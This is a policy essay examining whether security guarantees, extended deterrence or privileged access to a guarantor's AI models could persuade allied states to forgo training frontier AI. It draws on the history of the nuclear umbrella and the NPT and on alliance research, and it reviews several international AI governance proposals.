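# Security alliances and extended deterrence as an inducement to forgo frontier AI

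## The nuclear umbrella and what it would mean to forgo frontier AI

Extended deterrence is a state's promise to deter attacks on its allies as well as on itself, if necessary with nuclear weapons. A promise that relies on nuclear weapons is commonly called a nuclear umbrella. The United States first extended one to its European NATO allies, which faced much larger Soviet armies, and then to Japan, South Korea and Australia. Its main purpose was to prevent an attack, but Creedon (2026), in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that the commitments also served to dissuade allies from developing their own nuclear weapons.

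A similar bargain might persuade a state not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under this proposal, the guarantor (the protecting state) would offer to defend the ally or let it use the guarantor's best models on better terms than other states get. In return, the ally would agree not to train frontier models itself. The proposal appeals to people who want limits on AI development because two or three developers can reach an agreement and verify compliance more easily than ten can.

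### What the nuclear promise consists of

An ordinary defence treaty commits each party to help any other that is attacked, but usually does not specify how. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, for example, obliges each member to take the action it thinks necessary, and does not mention nuclear weapons. A state could keep such a promise by sending a modest force after the fighting has started. Extended deterrence is a greater commitment, because the guarantor threatens potential attackers in advance and, if it carries out the threat, may have its own cities struck in reply. *Preventing the Nuclear Jungle* (Bradley, 2024) quotes congressional testimony by Elaine Bunn, a former US defence official, who found it "amazing" that the United States would take such a risk for another country.

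Bradley, an analyst at the US military command in charge of nuclear forces, distinguishes extended deterrence, which aims to dissuade an adversary from attacking, from assurance, which aims to convince an ally that it will be protected. Assurance is harder because a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear response may well deter an adversary, but an ally with the same chance of rescue will look for other ways to protect itself. A bargain over AI depends on assurance because the ally decides whether to build it.

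The United States therefore made the promise tangible by stationing troops and nuclear weapons on allied territory. It kept troops in West Germany and South Korea, where an invasion would have killed Americans in its first hours and made it hard for a president to stay out of the war. From the mid-1950s, as Creedon recounts, NATO countries supplied and guarded the storage sites while American personnel looked after the weapons and kept command of them. Some allies' aircraft were to carry American bombs in wartime, which several members of Congress thought amounted to giving up control. By 1966 there were more than 7,000 American nuclear weapons in western Europe. South Korea, which had no part in delivering them, hosted about 1,000 at the peak in the mid-1960s, and the last 100 or so left in 1991.

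The umbrella also involves joint planning. NATO has long-standing procedures for consulting on nuclear matters, while the Asian allies had much less until recently. In 2023 the United States and South Korea agreed to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to share information and plan together. Allies under the umbrella have been consulted, sometimes given a role, and shown many visible signs of commitment, but none has been given a weapon it could use on its own authority.

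### Abandonment, entrapment and the treaty

Allies most fear abandonment, which is the guarantor's failure to keep its promise when they need it. Bradley raises the question strategists have debated for decades, whether the United States would sacrifice San Francisco for Tokyo. This fear is stronger because the most likely route to nuclear war starts with a conventional war in the allies' own region.

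Entrapment is the opposite fear, that an alliance will drag a state into a war it would rather avoid. Guarantors worry about being drawn in by reckless allies, and allies worry because hosting foreign bases and weapons makes them targets in other countries' conflicts. The two fears are hard to address together because stationing weapons on an ally's soil makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely.

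States formally renounced nuclear weapons in a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. President Kennedy had predicted in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. The treaty recognised five, which undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other state that joined promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check its civilian nuclear material, but kept the right to nuclear power.

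Bradley argues that the umbrella allowed American allies to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states, though it is disputed how much this was due to guarantees and how much to threats. The allies that signed did not lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. Bradley describes Japan, South Korea and Australia as more than technically capable of it, and cites Shigeru Ishiba, a former Japanese defence minister, who argued in 2017 that Japan ought to have the necessary technology in case it ever wanted a bomb. Keeping the skills and facilities to build something quickly, without building it, is known as hedging.

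### What a state would stop doing, and what it would keep

A state that forgoes frontier AI agrees not to train frontier models but remains free to buy, adapt and run models that others have made. Training is the expensive stage, in which a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to process vast amounts of data and produce the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) similarly distinguishes "training sovereignty" from "inference sovereignty". A state that forgoes frontier AI gives up training sovereignty at the frontier but can keep as much inference sovereignty as it can afford.

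A state that forgoes frontier AI could still make considerable use of AI. It could own data centres and run a model licensed from the guarantor in them. It could also download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, and run it without the developer's continuing permission. It could adapt such a model to its own language or civil service. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that inference capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a national adaptation single-digit millions. They cite projections that a single frontier model will cost one to three billion dollars in late 2027.

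The line between permitted and forbidden training is harder to draw than the definition suggests. One way to draw it is to cap the computing used to train a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration used a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in an export control rule, which the Trump administration withdrew before its main obligations took effect. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, or three halvings, a state could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start.

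Whether that is a problem depends on the pledge's purpose. If the aim is to limit the number of states competing at the frontier, it hardly matters that an ally's models improve, so long as they stay behind. If the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, the ceiling on training has to fall every year, or the pledge has to cover more than training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the broader approach for states that join. The agreement would prohibit large-scale training and allow medium-scale training under inspection. Unlike a pledge that covers only training, it would also restrict research that contributes to frontier development.

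An agreement that let countries run AI models but not train frontier ones would resemble the NPT, which lets states without nuclear weapons run reactors but not build bombs, though the parallel is limited. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, and notes the standard objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy. A country that renounced the bomb could still generate as much nuclear electricity as it liked, whereas one that renounces frontier training stays out of part of a commercial industry. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making, partly because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative.

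Hedging also differs from the nuclear case. The chips that serve a model to millions of users can, for the most part, also train one. An ally that gave up frontier AI but had large data centres and good engineers would keep much of what it needed to reverse that decision.

### Who is at the frontier now

Very few states have a frontier model to give up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. On either estimate, the rest of the world, allied or not, has less than a fifth. China also trails the United States in model quality, by an average of seven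 months since 2023, according to another Epoch AI estimate cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

The allies do slightly better on a looser measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts "notable" models, which are hand-picked and include historically significant and highly cited systems as well as the most advanced. For 2025 it lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Britain's best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

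Among independent allied developers, the French company Mistral has probably come closest to the frontier. In October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Large 4 scored 41% on a test of coding agents, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, from the American company Anthropic. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained the model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, whereas Colossus 2, the American data centre that Woodward and Rogoyski use as a yardstick, has some 550,000.

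On those figures, if each of Mistral's chips sustained 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for training, two months' work would come to roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the 2025 American threshold. A pledge that capped training compute at that threshold would therefore have allowed Europe's leading model. It would constrain Mistral if the company raised the money to train a successor several times larger.

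Other allied efforts are further back:

- **South Korea.** The government is running a contest to choose national developers, and Asia Business Daily's *LG, SKT, and Upstage Advance in IAFM Phase 2* (2026) names LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage as the three survivors of the August round. Money Today (2026) reported the same day that the science ministry was considering a major restructuring, because it judged the gap to the global frontier significant.
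- **Japan.** IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Noetra, a model developer with 44 Japanese companies behind it, Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda at the core. It is part of a government programme worth one trillion yen. A SoftBank-led venture covered in The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* hopes to have a model of about a trillion parameters by the end of the decade, a size Mistral has already reached.
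- **Canada and Germany.** Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they planned to join forces, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026), with €500 million in financing from the German retail group Schwarz.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the two leaders is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. If they are right, most allies would be giving up the option to pursue frontier AI later, and the guarantor would be offering protection in return for restraint that cost and scarcity already impose. Governments act as though that option has value. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts 184 state-backed projects to make countries more self-reliant in AI. They span 67 countries, and there was only one such project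 in January 2023. Most of the model projects whose origins are public adapt a foreign open-weight model, which a pledge would allow. But the share that train from scratch has risen to about 40%, because governments worry that foreign suppliers might cut them off. All of these home-grown models are far behind the frontier.

CNAS also judges that not even America's closest allies will accept full dependence on American AI. An ally that gave up frontier training would not be fully dependent, since it could still run models from elsewhere. But if every ally gave up frontier training, the only frontier models left would be American or Chinese.

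### Whether anyone has asked

No government appears to have asked an ally to forgo frontier AI. The closest existing arrangement is the American one with the United Arab Emirates, which accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for access to chips and a very large data-centre project. Those terms govern whom the Emirates work with, but they have not kept the country from producing its own family of models, Falcon.

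Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* that in mid-2026 the Trump administration was criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry of its own, in the same weeks that it was restricting allied access to the most capable American models. "They're losing their way entrepreneurially," Trump said of the Europeans. To ask European allies to forgo frontier AI, the United States would have to reverse that message.

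Researchers have come closer than governments to proposing a security guarantee in exchange for a promise not to train frontier AI, but the two proposals below stop short of it. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe under which participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI broadly and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-participants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to conduct frontier training runs together, so that allies that might otherwise each attempt their own project would share one.

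There are three views of whether such an exchange could work. One is that protection can replace a national capability, because a state that trusts a stronger ally to defend it needs its own frontier models much less. Another is that access is the better inducement, because most governments want the use of frontier AI, which a guarantor can supply directly. The sceptical view is that neither offer makes up for the economic loss, because a state that stays out of frontier development gives up income, skills and bargaining power that no ally will replace.

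## The case that protection can replace a national capability

ChinaTalk's *Will Everyone Get Nukes?* calls extended deterrence America's "best non-proliferation tool". The hope that protection could also limit the spread of frontier AI rests on the broader claim that a state with a strong ally needs fewer arms of its own.

### What arms and allies cost

The theory behind this comes from work on how states choose between arms and alliances. Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, argues that arms take money from other uses, while alliances limit a state's freedom of action because it has to drop aims that conflict with its allies'. Both provoke opposition at home, which a government weighs along with the military benefits. Morrow's main case is the 1860s, when Prussia's rise threatened both Austria and France. They never allied against it, and Morrow argues that this was because each found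 it politically easier to arm alone.

When a strong state protects a weaker one, the weaker state gets security and the stronger one gets influence, such as economic concessions or the right to set up bases. A pledge to forgo frontier AI would be another such concession.

Kimball (2009), in *Explaining the Relationship between Foreign Policy Substitution & the Distributional Dilemma*, compares an alliance to outsourcing. If an ally can supply part of a country's security for less than the country would spend to produce it itself, the government can keep the same level of protection and spend the savings on things voters want, such as welfare. A protected country that left frontier AI training to its guarantor could save a good deal in the same way.

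Few states rely entirely on allies for their defence, because an ally may fail to turn up. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2018), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, draw on work by the political scientist Gerald Sorokin, who treated a state's own arms as insurance against abandonment, with the state keeping more arms when the risk is greater. Even a reliable ally needs time to mobilise, so the state also needs enough forces to hold out until help arrives. On this account, a guarantee should reduce a state's own efforts without ending them, and should reduce them more when the state trusts the guarantor more.

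### Whether protected states arm less

DiGiuseppe and Poast tested this on military spending from 1950 to 2001, using 5,889 observations, each covering one country in one year. They compared states that had a defence pact with a democracy, states that had one with a non-democracy, and states that had none. They expected only pacts with democracies to affect spending, reasoning that elected leaders find it harder to abandon a ratified treaty. Their models controlled for the size of the economy, wars, rivals' military spending and the previous year's budget.

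The study found no effect when all defence pacts were lumped together. When pacts with democracies were counted separately, having one was associated with about 5% lower military spending in the same year, or 17.6% under a different statistical method. Because each year's budget largely follows the last one, small reductions accumulate. In the study's simulation, a state with a democratic ally spent 39% less after twenty years than a state with no alliance. The finding held after controlling for NATO membership and alliances with the United States, so it does not seem to come only from Europeans relying on Washington.

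However, the 5% figure compares states with the same degree of peacetime military coordination. DiGiuseppe and Poast score coordination from zero, for no defensive alliance, to three, for an alliance that provides for bases or joint troop placements, and each step is associated with roughly 2.5% more spending. A state that moved from no alliance to a democratic ally with bases on its soil would climb three steps, and the increase would slightly more than cancel the 5% reduction. Japan, South Korea and West Germany all hosted American forces, so the result is weakest for the alliances that most resemble a nuclear umbrella.

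The most likely reason is that guarantors station troops where the danger is greatest, and states in danger also arm themselves. The main objection to the whole approach is that arms and allies are often complements, meaning that states acquire more of both at once. Kimball lists studies on each side. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* gives the example of West Germany, which hosted around 250,000 American troops and was still one of NATO's highest spenders on defence, partly because American officials threatened to withdraw those troops unless it contributed more.

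West Germany's example suggests that an alliance can increase an ally's total military effort while removing one capability from it. West Germany had a large army but no nuclear weapons of its own. The United States wanted it to have more tanks but no bomb, and used the same protection to press for both. According to E-International Relations, guarantors sometimes even tolerate low military spending in return for other concessions, including nuclear restraint. Under a similar arrangement, an ally could spend more on AI for defence, by adapting existing models and hiring cyber specialists, without training a frontier model. Studies of total military spending cannot show whether an ally has given up a particular capability in this way, but research on guarantees and nuclear programmes provides more relevant evidence.

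This answer works less well for AI, because a frontier model would work inside the cyber, intelligence and planning systems that the guarantor wants its ally to strengthen. Nuclear weapons are easier to separate from the rest of an arsenal, and an army can train for decades without them.

### What a guarantor will offer

A guarantor has its own reasons for giving one kind of help and withholding another. In 2015 the United States had 32 treaty allies, which together received 2% of its foreign military financing, while five countries without a treaty received over 90%. *To arm or to ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) explains this pattern by whether the other state faces the same enemies as the guarantor and whether it can hold its own against its main enemy.

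| | The other state is weaker than its main enemy | The other state can hold its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Security interests closely match** | Defence treaty and substantial arms | Defence treaty without substantial arms |
| **Security interests partly match** | Substantial arms, but no unconditional treaty | Neither |

A patron's offer can change, as it did for Taiwan. The United States gave Taiwan a treaty and substantial arms from 1954, when both governments saw communist China as a threat. Once Washington wanted better relations with Beijing, it ended the alliance in 1979 but kept supplying arms. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues tested their explanation against declassified American documents about Taiwan and Israel, and found that strategic concerns like these mattered more to officials than domestic lobbying or arms sales.

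In AI, a promise to respond to an attack on an ally would correspond to the treaty, and handing over powerful models to the arms. The allies whose restraint matters most are those with the money and engineers to approach the frontier. If they are also strong enough to look after themselves, a guarantor following this logic would prefer to give them a promise and keep its best models. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues also caution that advanced weapons can pass on technology that makes the recipient less dependent later. The guarantor may therefore prefer to offer protection alone, whether or not the ally wants that.

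### Security reasons for a national model

An ally might want its own frontier model for cyber defence, intelligence, military planning or protection against coercion. A guarantor could meet some of these needs much better than others.

Cyber defence is the most immediate need. A model that helps defenders find flaws in software can help attackers find the same flaws, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) reports that leaps in AI models are making middle powers anxious about their security. A guarantor could warn allies of new attack methods, help repair their systems and threaten to retaliate for serious attacks. The United States may also learn early what new models can do, since a 2026 executive order asks developers to let government agencies test them for 30 days before release. But retaliation is poorly suited to constant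 small intrusions, many of them by criminals, so most of the protection would have to come from practical help, which requires the ally to let foreign specialists or models into its networks.

A guarantor could share its intelligence analysis, so that an ally could learn that a neighbour was massing troops without needing its own model to sift through satellite images. The ally would have more trouble checking the guarantor's conclusions, and it could not expect candid reports on the guarantor's own plans. An ally that wanted an independent view would still need good models, though somewhat older ones running in its own data centre might be enough for much of the work.

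If the guarantor fights alongside the ally, the two can plan military operations together using the guarantor's models, much as NATO members consult on nuclear weapons they do not control. If the ally fights alone, it needs systems that will keep working without the guarantor's approval. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* warns that states are adopting foreign models for military use, often without adequate protection against their withdrawal. The same article describes the conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 as the first in which the American military used frontier AI on such a scale. The conflict also included the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. A guarantor could offer traditional protection against such strikes by defending an ally's data centres from missiles.

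A security guarantee works best against coercion by a rival. If a hostile state used its lead in AI to threaten an ally's power grid, the guarantor could threaten something of equal value in return. But an ally may also fear coercion by the guarantor, and the guarantor's promise does little to relieve that fear. A Chatham House paper on investment in defence AI (2026) lists concern about technological dependence among the reasons more countries are developing their own AI. These countries are also developing "chokepoints", steps in the supply chain that they control and others need. A state that gave up frontier training would become safer from everyone else but more dependent on the guarantor.

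### How credible the promise has to be

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that a national frontier model would give an ally security worth 100 and cost 60, for a net gain of 40. A guarantee would give the same security if the guarantor kept its word, but the ally would lose autonomy worth 20. If the ally puts the chance that the guarantor will keep its word at *c*, the guarantee is worth 100*c* − 20. The ally should accept when

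100*c* − 20 > 40, or *c* > 0.6.

The ally only needs to think the guarantor somewhat more likely than not to deliver, because building a model is expensive too. If the model cost 80, the net gain from building would fall to 20, and the ally would accept the guarantee if it thought the guarantor more than 40% likely to deliver. If the model still cost 60 but the guarantee took away autonomy worth 50, the ally would need to be more than 90% sure.

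The result changes again if the ally could not build an equal model. Suppose its best effort would still cost 60 but give only 50 in security. It would do better to build nothing, so any guarantee with a credibility above 0.2 would leave it better off. This is probably closer to most American allies' position today, so a guarantor would not need to be very credible to win their agreement.

The calculation counts only security and leaves out the income and skills that a national AI industry would bring. It also treats credibility as a single number, when an ally might trust some parts of a promise and doubt others. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) explains that nuclear guarantees are hard to believe because the stakes are existential for the ally, and probably for the aggressor, but not for the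 guarantor. An ally could reasonably expect American help in securing its hospitals against hackers, because giving that help puts no American city at risk. It would find a threat to go to war over a cyberattack on those hospitals much harder to believe.

An ally also cannot assume that a democratic guarantor will be reliable. Nieman and Gibler dispute the premise behind DiGiuseppe and Poast's study and point out that France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 although both were democracies. They think junior partners are right to ask for troops, training and weapons as well as a treaty. For AI, the equivalent might be a permanent team of the guarantor's engineers working on the ally's networks.

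An ally can also prepare for losing access to the best models. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) recommends that Europe acquire "AI latency", the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly if this happens. The idea comes from nuclear hedging. European governments would practise adapting open-weight models, share computing power and data, and keep people who know how to train a model from scratch. They would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions.

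In the invented example, suppose this insurance costs 10 and provides security worth 50 if the guarantor fails. The package of guarantee and insurance is then worth 100*c* + 50(1 − *c*) − 30, which exceeds 40 when *c* is above 0.4. An ally that keeps the ability to reverse its decision can accept a weaker promise. But the guarantor gets a less secure pledge, because the ally could break it sooner.

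### Who argues for it

Few people advocate offering protection alone in exchange for AI restraint. They more often combine it with other inducements, such as money and access to models. The proposals that Hatz reviews draw mainly on inspections, arms control and deterrence between rivals, and she describes none based on an alliance guarantee. One, "NPT+", would allow limited spread of advanced AI, with rules on use and a share of the benefits. Another, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", relies on rivals' ability to sabotage each other's AI projects. It discourages a bid for dominance by threatening the state that attempts it, whereas an alliance guarantee offers safety to a state that holds back.

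Ward-Jackson and McBride come close to the umbrella argument because they accept that Europe need not build a frontier model. However, they argue from cost and the skills Europe already has, so their case does not depend on Europe trusting an American promise.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a different promise that would address fear of the leading state itself. Under what they call a sovereignty guarantee, a state ahead in AI would promise not to develop technology that could defeat other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons that threaten them. It would not have to commit to defending other states. Devices built into AI chips might help others check that it was complying, though Aarne and Petrie regard much of this as speculative.

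Such a promise could make an ally less afraid of its guarantor, but the ally might still fall far behind. Writing on the forum LessWrong, eva b uses "Vassal's Wager" to mean siding with a superpower and hoping that it will respect one's sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect that states that are behind in AI may prefer an agreement that preserves the balance of power, and may press for it early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

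## The case for offering access to an ally's models

A guarantor could offer an ally access to its frontier models in return for the ally agreeing not to build its own, whereas a military guarantee alone would protect the ally without giving it the technology. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should seek access deals of this kind, because they need frontier AI and cannot realistically build it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a large enough market, or enough regulatory influence, to affect how developers deploy their models. France and Canada are borderline cases because they host Mistral and Cohere, respectively.

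Leicht gives three reasons for wanting the best models rather than merely good ones. Firms with weaker AI could lose business to foreign rivals with stronger AI. Government offices could be overwhelmed by AI-written filings and legal challenges. Criminals and hostile states will attack with something close to the best models, whatever the defenders have. Leicht admits that some uses may never need a frontier model, but thinks the need is likely enough that a responsible government should not go without one.

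Access can only work as an inducement if the ally could not get it anyway. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that efforts to share AI may be redundant if the market spreads it just as fast. In January 2025 a subscription that included OpenAI's o1 model cost $20 a month worldwide, and no government would have given up a national programme for that. The offer became more valuable after the United States restricted allies' access, which Axios reported in mid-2026. A guarantor that restricts its best models can offer access to them in trade, but it has also shown its allies that it can take access away.

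### Benefits and power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of offer. Benefit-sharing gives another state gains from AI that leave the balance of power between the two states roughly unchanged, while power-sharing shifts that balance. Cash, monitored use of a model and help with cyber defence are usually benefits. A copy of a frontier model's weights, offensive military technology or a veto over a model's release would be power. The line is blurred, because a very large payment that the giver could not take back would also make the receiver more powerful.

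michel argues that if the United States wanted a state to give up its own advanced AI programme, it might have to share power as well as benefits. A state that stops building falls further behind the developer, and if the developer then stopped supplying the benefits, the state would have neither those nor a programme. A state that held model weights or a veto would still have something, and could give the developer more reason to keep the bargain.

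The argument is strongest for China, which is michel's main example and has a frontier programme to give up. An ally whose best effort would trail the frontier by a year or more would give up much less, so benefits might be enough to persuade it. But it could come to demand more because, as michel points out, states that expect a reward for slowing down have a reason to speed up first to gain bargaining power. A guarantor would therefore need to offer less if it approached allies before they had spent much on their own programmes.

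### Forms of access, from least to most generous

With commercial access over the internet, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and customers send it requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software use the model directly. The ally gets current models without paying to train them. The developer can monitor requests, filter answers and refuse customers, and either it or its government can end the service within days. The two main remaining risks are that some misuse will get past the filters and that customers can imitate the model by training a cheaper one on its answers, a technique called distillation. Leicht lists distillation among the methods that national champions use to follow the frontier cheaply, so even this limited access could help an ally break its promise to forgo frontier AI.

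**Early access for testing** lets the ally's specialists examine a model before its release, so they learn what attackers may soon be able to do and have some time to repair their systems. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers a more modest arrangement, in which the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, would share evaluation tools, results and forecasts with partner institutes. The partners could then avoid duplicating work and contribute their own research sooner.

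Allied testers can work quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model launched on 16 July 2026. The two governments published their findings a week later, four days before the deadline the model's developer had set for releasing the weights. When the model belongs to the guarantor, a tester with early access might leak its weaknesses. The guarantor can end the arrangement by not inviting the ally to test the next model. Testing is useful for defence but does little for the ally's economy, because the testers cannot deploy the model.

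A developer or cloud company can install its model in a data centre inside the ally's borders. The ally's data then stays in the country, and the guarantor would find it harder to divert the computing capacity to other customers. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends offering such infrastructure to partners worried about sovereignty, together with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. Confidential computing can also help hide a model's weights from the data centre's operators.

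The guarantor takes on a greater risk of theft and puts large numbers of chips where an ally could use them for training. Each side has some control over ending the arrangement. The developer can withhold updates and, if it holds the encryption keys, shut the model down, but the ally can keep the building and perhaps the chips, which it could use to run an open-weight model instead.

An ally with its own copy of a model's weights can inspect the model, adapt it and keep running it after a dispute with the guarantor. The ally still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's developer recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to serve that model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The guarantor cannot recall the copy, and a thief who obtained it could train away the model's safeguards. CNAS (2026) therefore recommends that the United States offer frontier capabilities to trusted markets through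 closed models, and offer open-weight models to markets that insist on them.

Haydn Belfield, who proposes the US-led allied partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests sending weights only to licensed bodies in each country. Monitors would check that the licensees did not copy the model or give it dangerous capabilities. Belfield compares this to a central plant that supplies low-enriched uranium to power stations. The comparison is optimistic, because a licensee who evaded the monitors could copy the weights any number of times, whereas a power station uses up its fuel.

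Once an ally has a copy of a model, in practice only the ally can end its use, but the copy goes out of date. Chinese developers are an average of seven months behind American ones, so a copy of the best American model would lose its advantage over Chinese models within about a year unless the guarantor sent a successor. The guarantor would still have leverage because it could withhold the next model.

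Allies could also vote on which models a project trains and when it releases them. This would address an ally's fear of the guarantor itself. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based project to build advanced AI jointly, partly so that states otherwise left out of the race could influence its direction.

The guarantor risks deadlock, or losing a vote on something it considers vital. It could walk out, but it would lose its partners' money and expertise, and a technical lock might stop it from continuing alone. Belfield describes "multiparty control", a feature of future chips that would prevent a training run from starting until every party had approved it cryptographically. Each ally would then have a veto that the guarantor could not easily ignore.

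A guarantor can also vary the quality of what it offers. It could supply a narrow medical model instead of a general one, a model one to three generations old, or a service that runs slowly or allows only a few copies at once. michel suggests all of these as ways to share AI without giving up a lead. These limits also make the offer less valuable to an ally, which may already be able to download an equally good model.

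### What the main proposals ask of allies

O'Keefe, Belfield and GovAI all want to use access, or AI's benefits more broadly, to win cooperation, while Leicht and co-authors treat access mainly as trade. Most of their proposals would let an ally accept the offer while still keeping its own frontier programme.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) presents shared benefits as compensation for the burden of regulating frontier AI. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training for local specialists and cash. O'Keefe worries that a state could collect chips and weights and then leave the arrangement, so the benefits have to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". This requirement favours reserved capacity on the guarantor's servers over a copy of the weights.

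An ally could join Chips for Peace and go on training frontier models, as long as its developers met the common safety standards. The agreement would try to keep high-risk models from states outside it, and members that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and software.

Belfield's partnership would require more. The United States, allied governments and large companies would pay for a shared computing cluster, which could eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada would contribute researchers, and countries such as France and Canada could contribute energy. The United States would host and secure the cluster.

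Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by majority and by votes weighted by contribution, and concludes that the United States would probably keep the final say. It would inform or consult its partners, who could object or withdraw. The template is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries that pay more are placed in higher tiers and get more technology and earlier access. Allies would therefore pay for frontier AI and get to use it, possibly with a copy of the weights, but would not vote on decisions.

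If a pilot project succeeded, the remaining private and national frontier projects could join the partnership. Belfield would not ban independent training, but the partnership would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them, which would leave outsiders to train smaller models. An ally would give up its own frontier programme for a share in a common one, and American companies would face the same pressure to join. Of the four proposals, this one comes closest to asking allies to forgo frontier AI.

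GovAI's report lists three things a leading state could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and the financial proceeds. According to the report, if the promise to share is credible, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the shared benefits than by entering a risky race. But Dennis and colleagues do not propose making restraint a condition of sharing, and they warn that restrictions on developing competing models could undermine a recipient's technological independence.

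Most of their examples concern low- and middle-income countries, few of which could approach the frontier anyway. Differential pricing might make a real difference to a poor country's schools and clinics, but it would hardly persuade France or South Korea to stop training models, since both can already afford the subscriptions. Those governments would want models they could not otherwise buy, or firm guarantees of supply.

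Leicht, whose main concern is such guarantees, co-wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) with Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar. The report proposes that the US government organise exporters into consortia, help finance projects and negotiate with buyers, concentrating on treaty allies and important undecided states in the Global South. Its main aim is to make American AI the world's default before China can offer a credible alternative.

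In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht considers the same trade from the buyer's side and judges ordinary API contracts too unreliable for a state to depend on. Governments should instead negotiate framework agreements with developers, covering their own use and setting terms for private firms. These should guard against three dangers:

- **Rising prices.** Buyers should be able to switch between suppliers.
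- **Rationed capacity.** They should use providers in several countries and perhaps build some data centres at home.
- **A complete cut-off.** They should run their most sensitive systems on secure domestic infrastructure, with a developer such as Mistral as a fallback for several allies.

Leicht does not ask allies to pledge to forgo frontier AI. They would stay out because competing at the frontier wastes money, and they could still give their own developers limited support as long as it did not come at the expense of imports. This restraint is easy to obtain, but a government could abandon it as soon as it thought its chances of competing had improved.

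American policy has followed a similar course. CNAS (2025) recommended promoting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute". The government does not ask buyers in its American AI Exports Program to stop building their own AI. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) described the program as still in its inception phase a year after its announcement. The program includes an initiative to bring partner countries' leading AI companies into the American offer, according to the Atlantic Council. In February 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios told governments that they could adopt American technology while their national champions developed their own, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. If allies can already use American AI while building their own, a guarantor that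 later asked for restraint would have to offer them something better.

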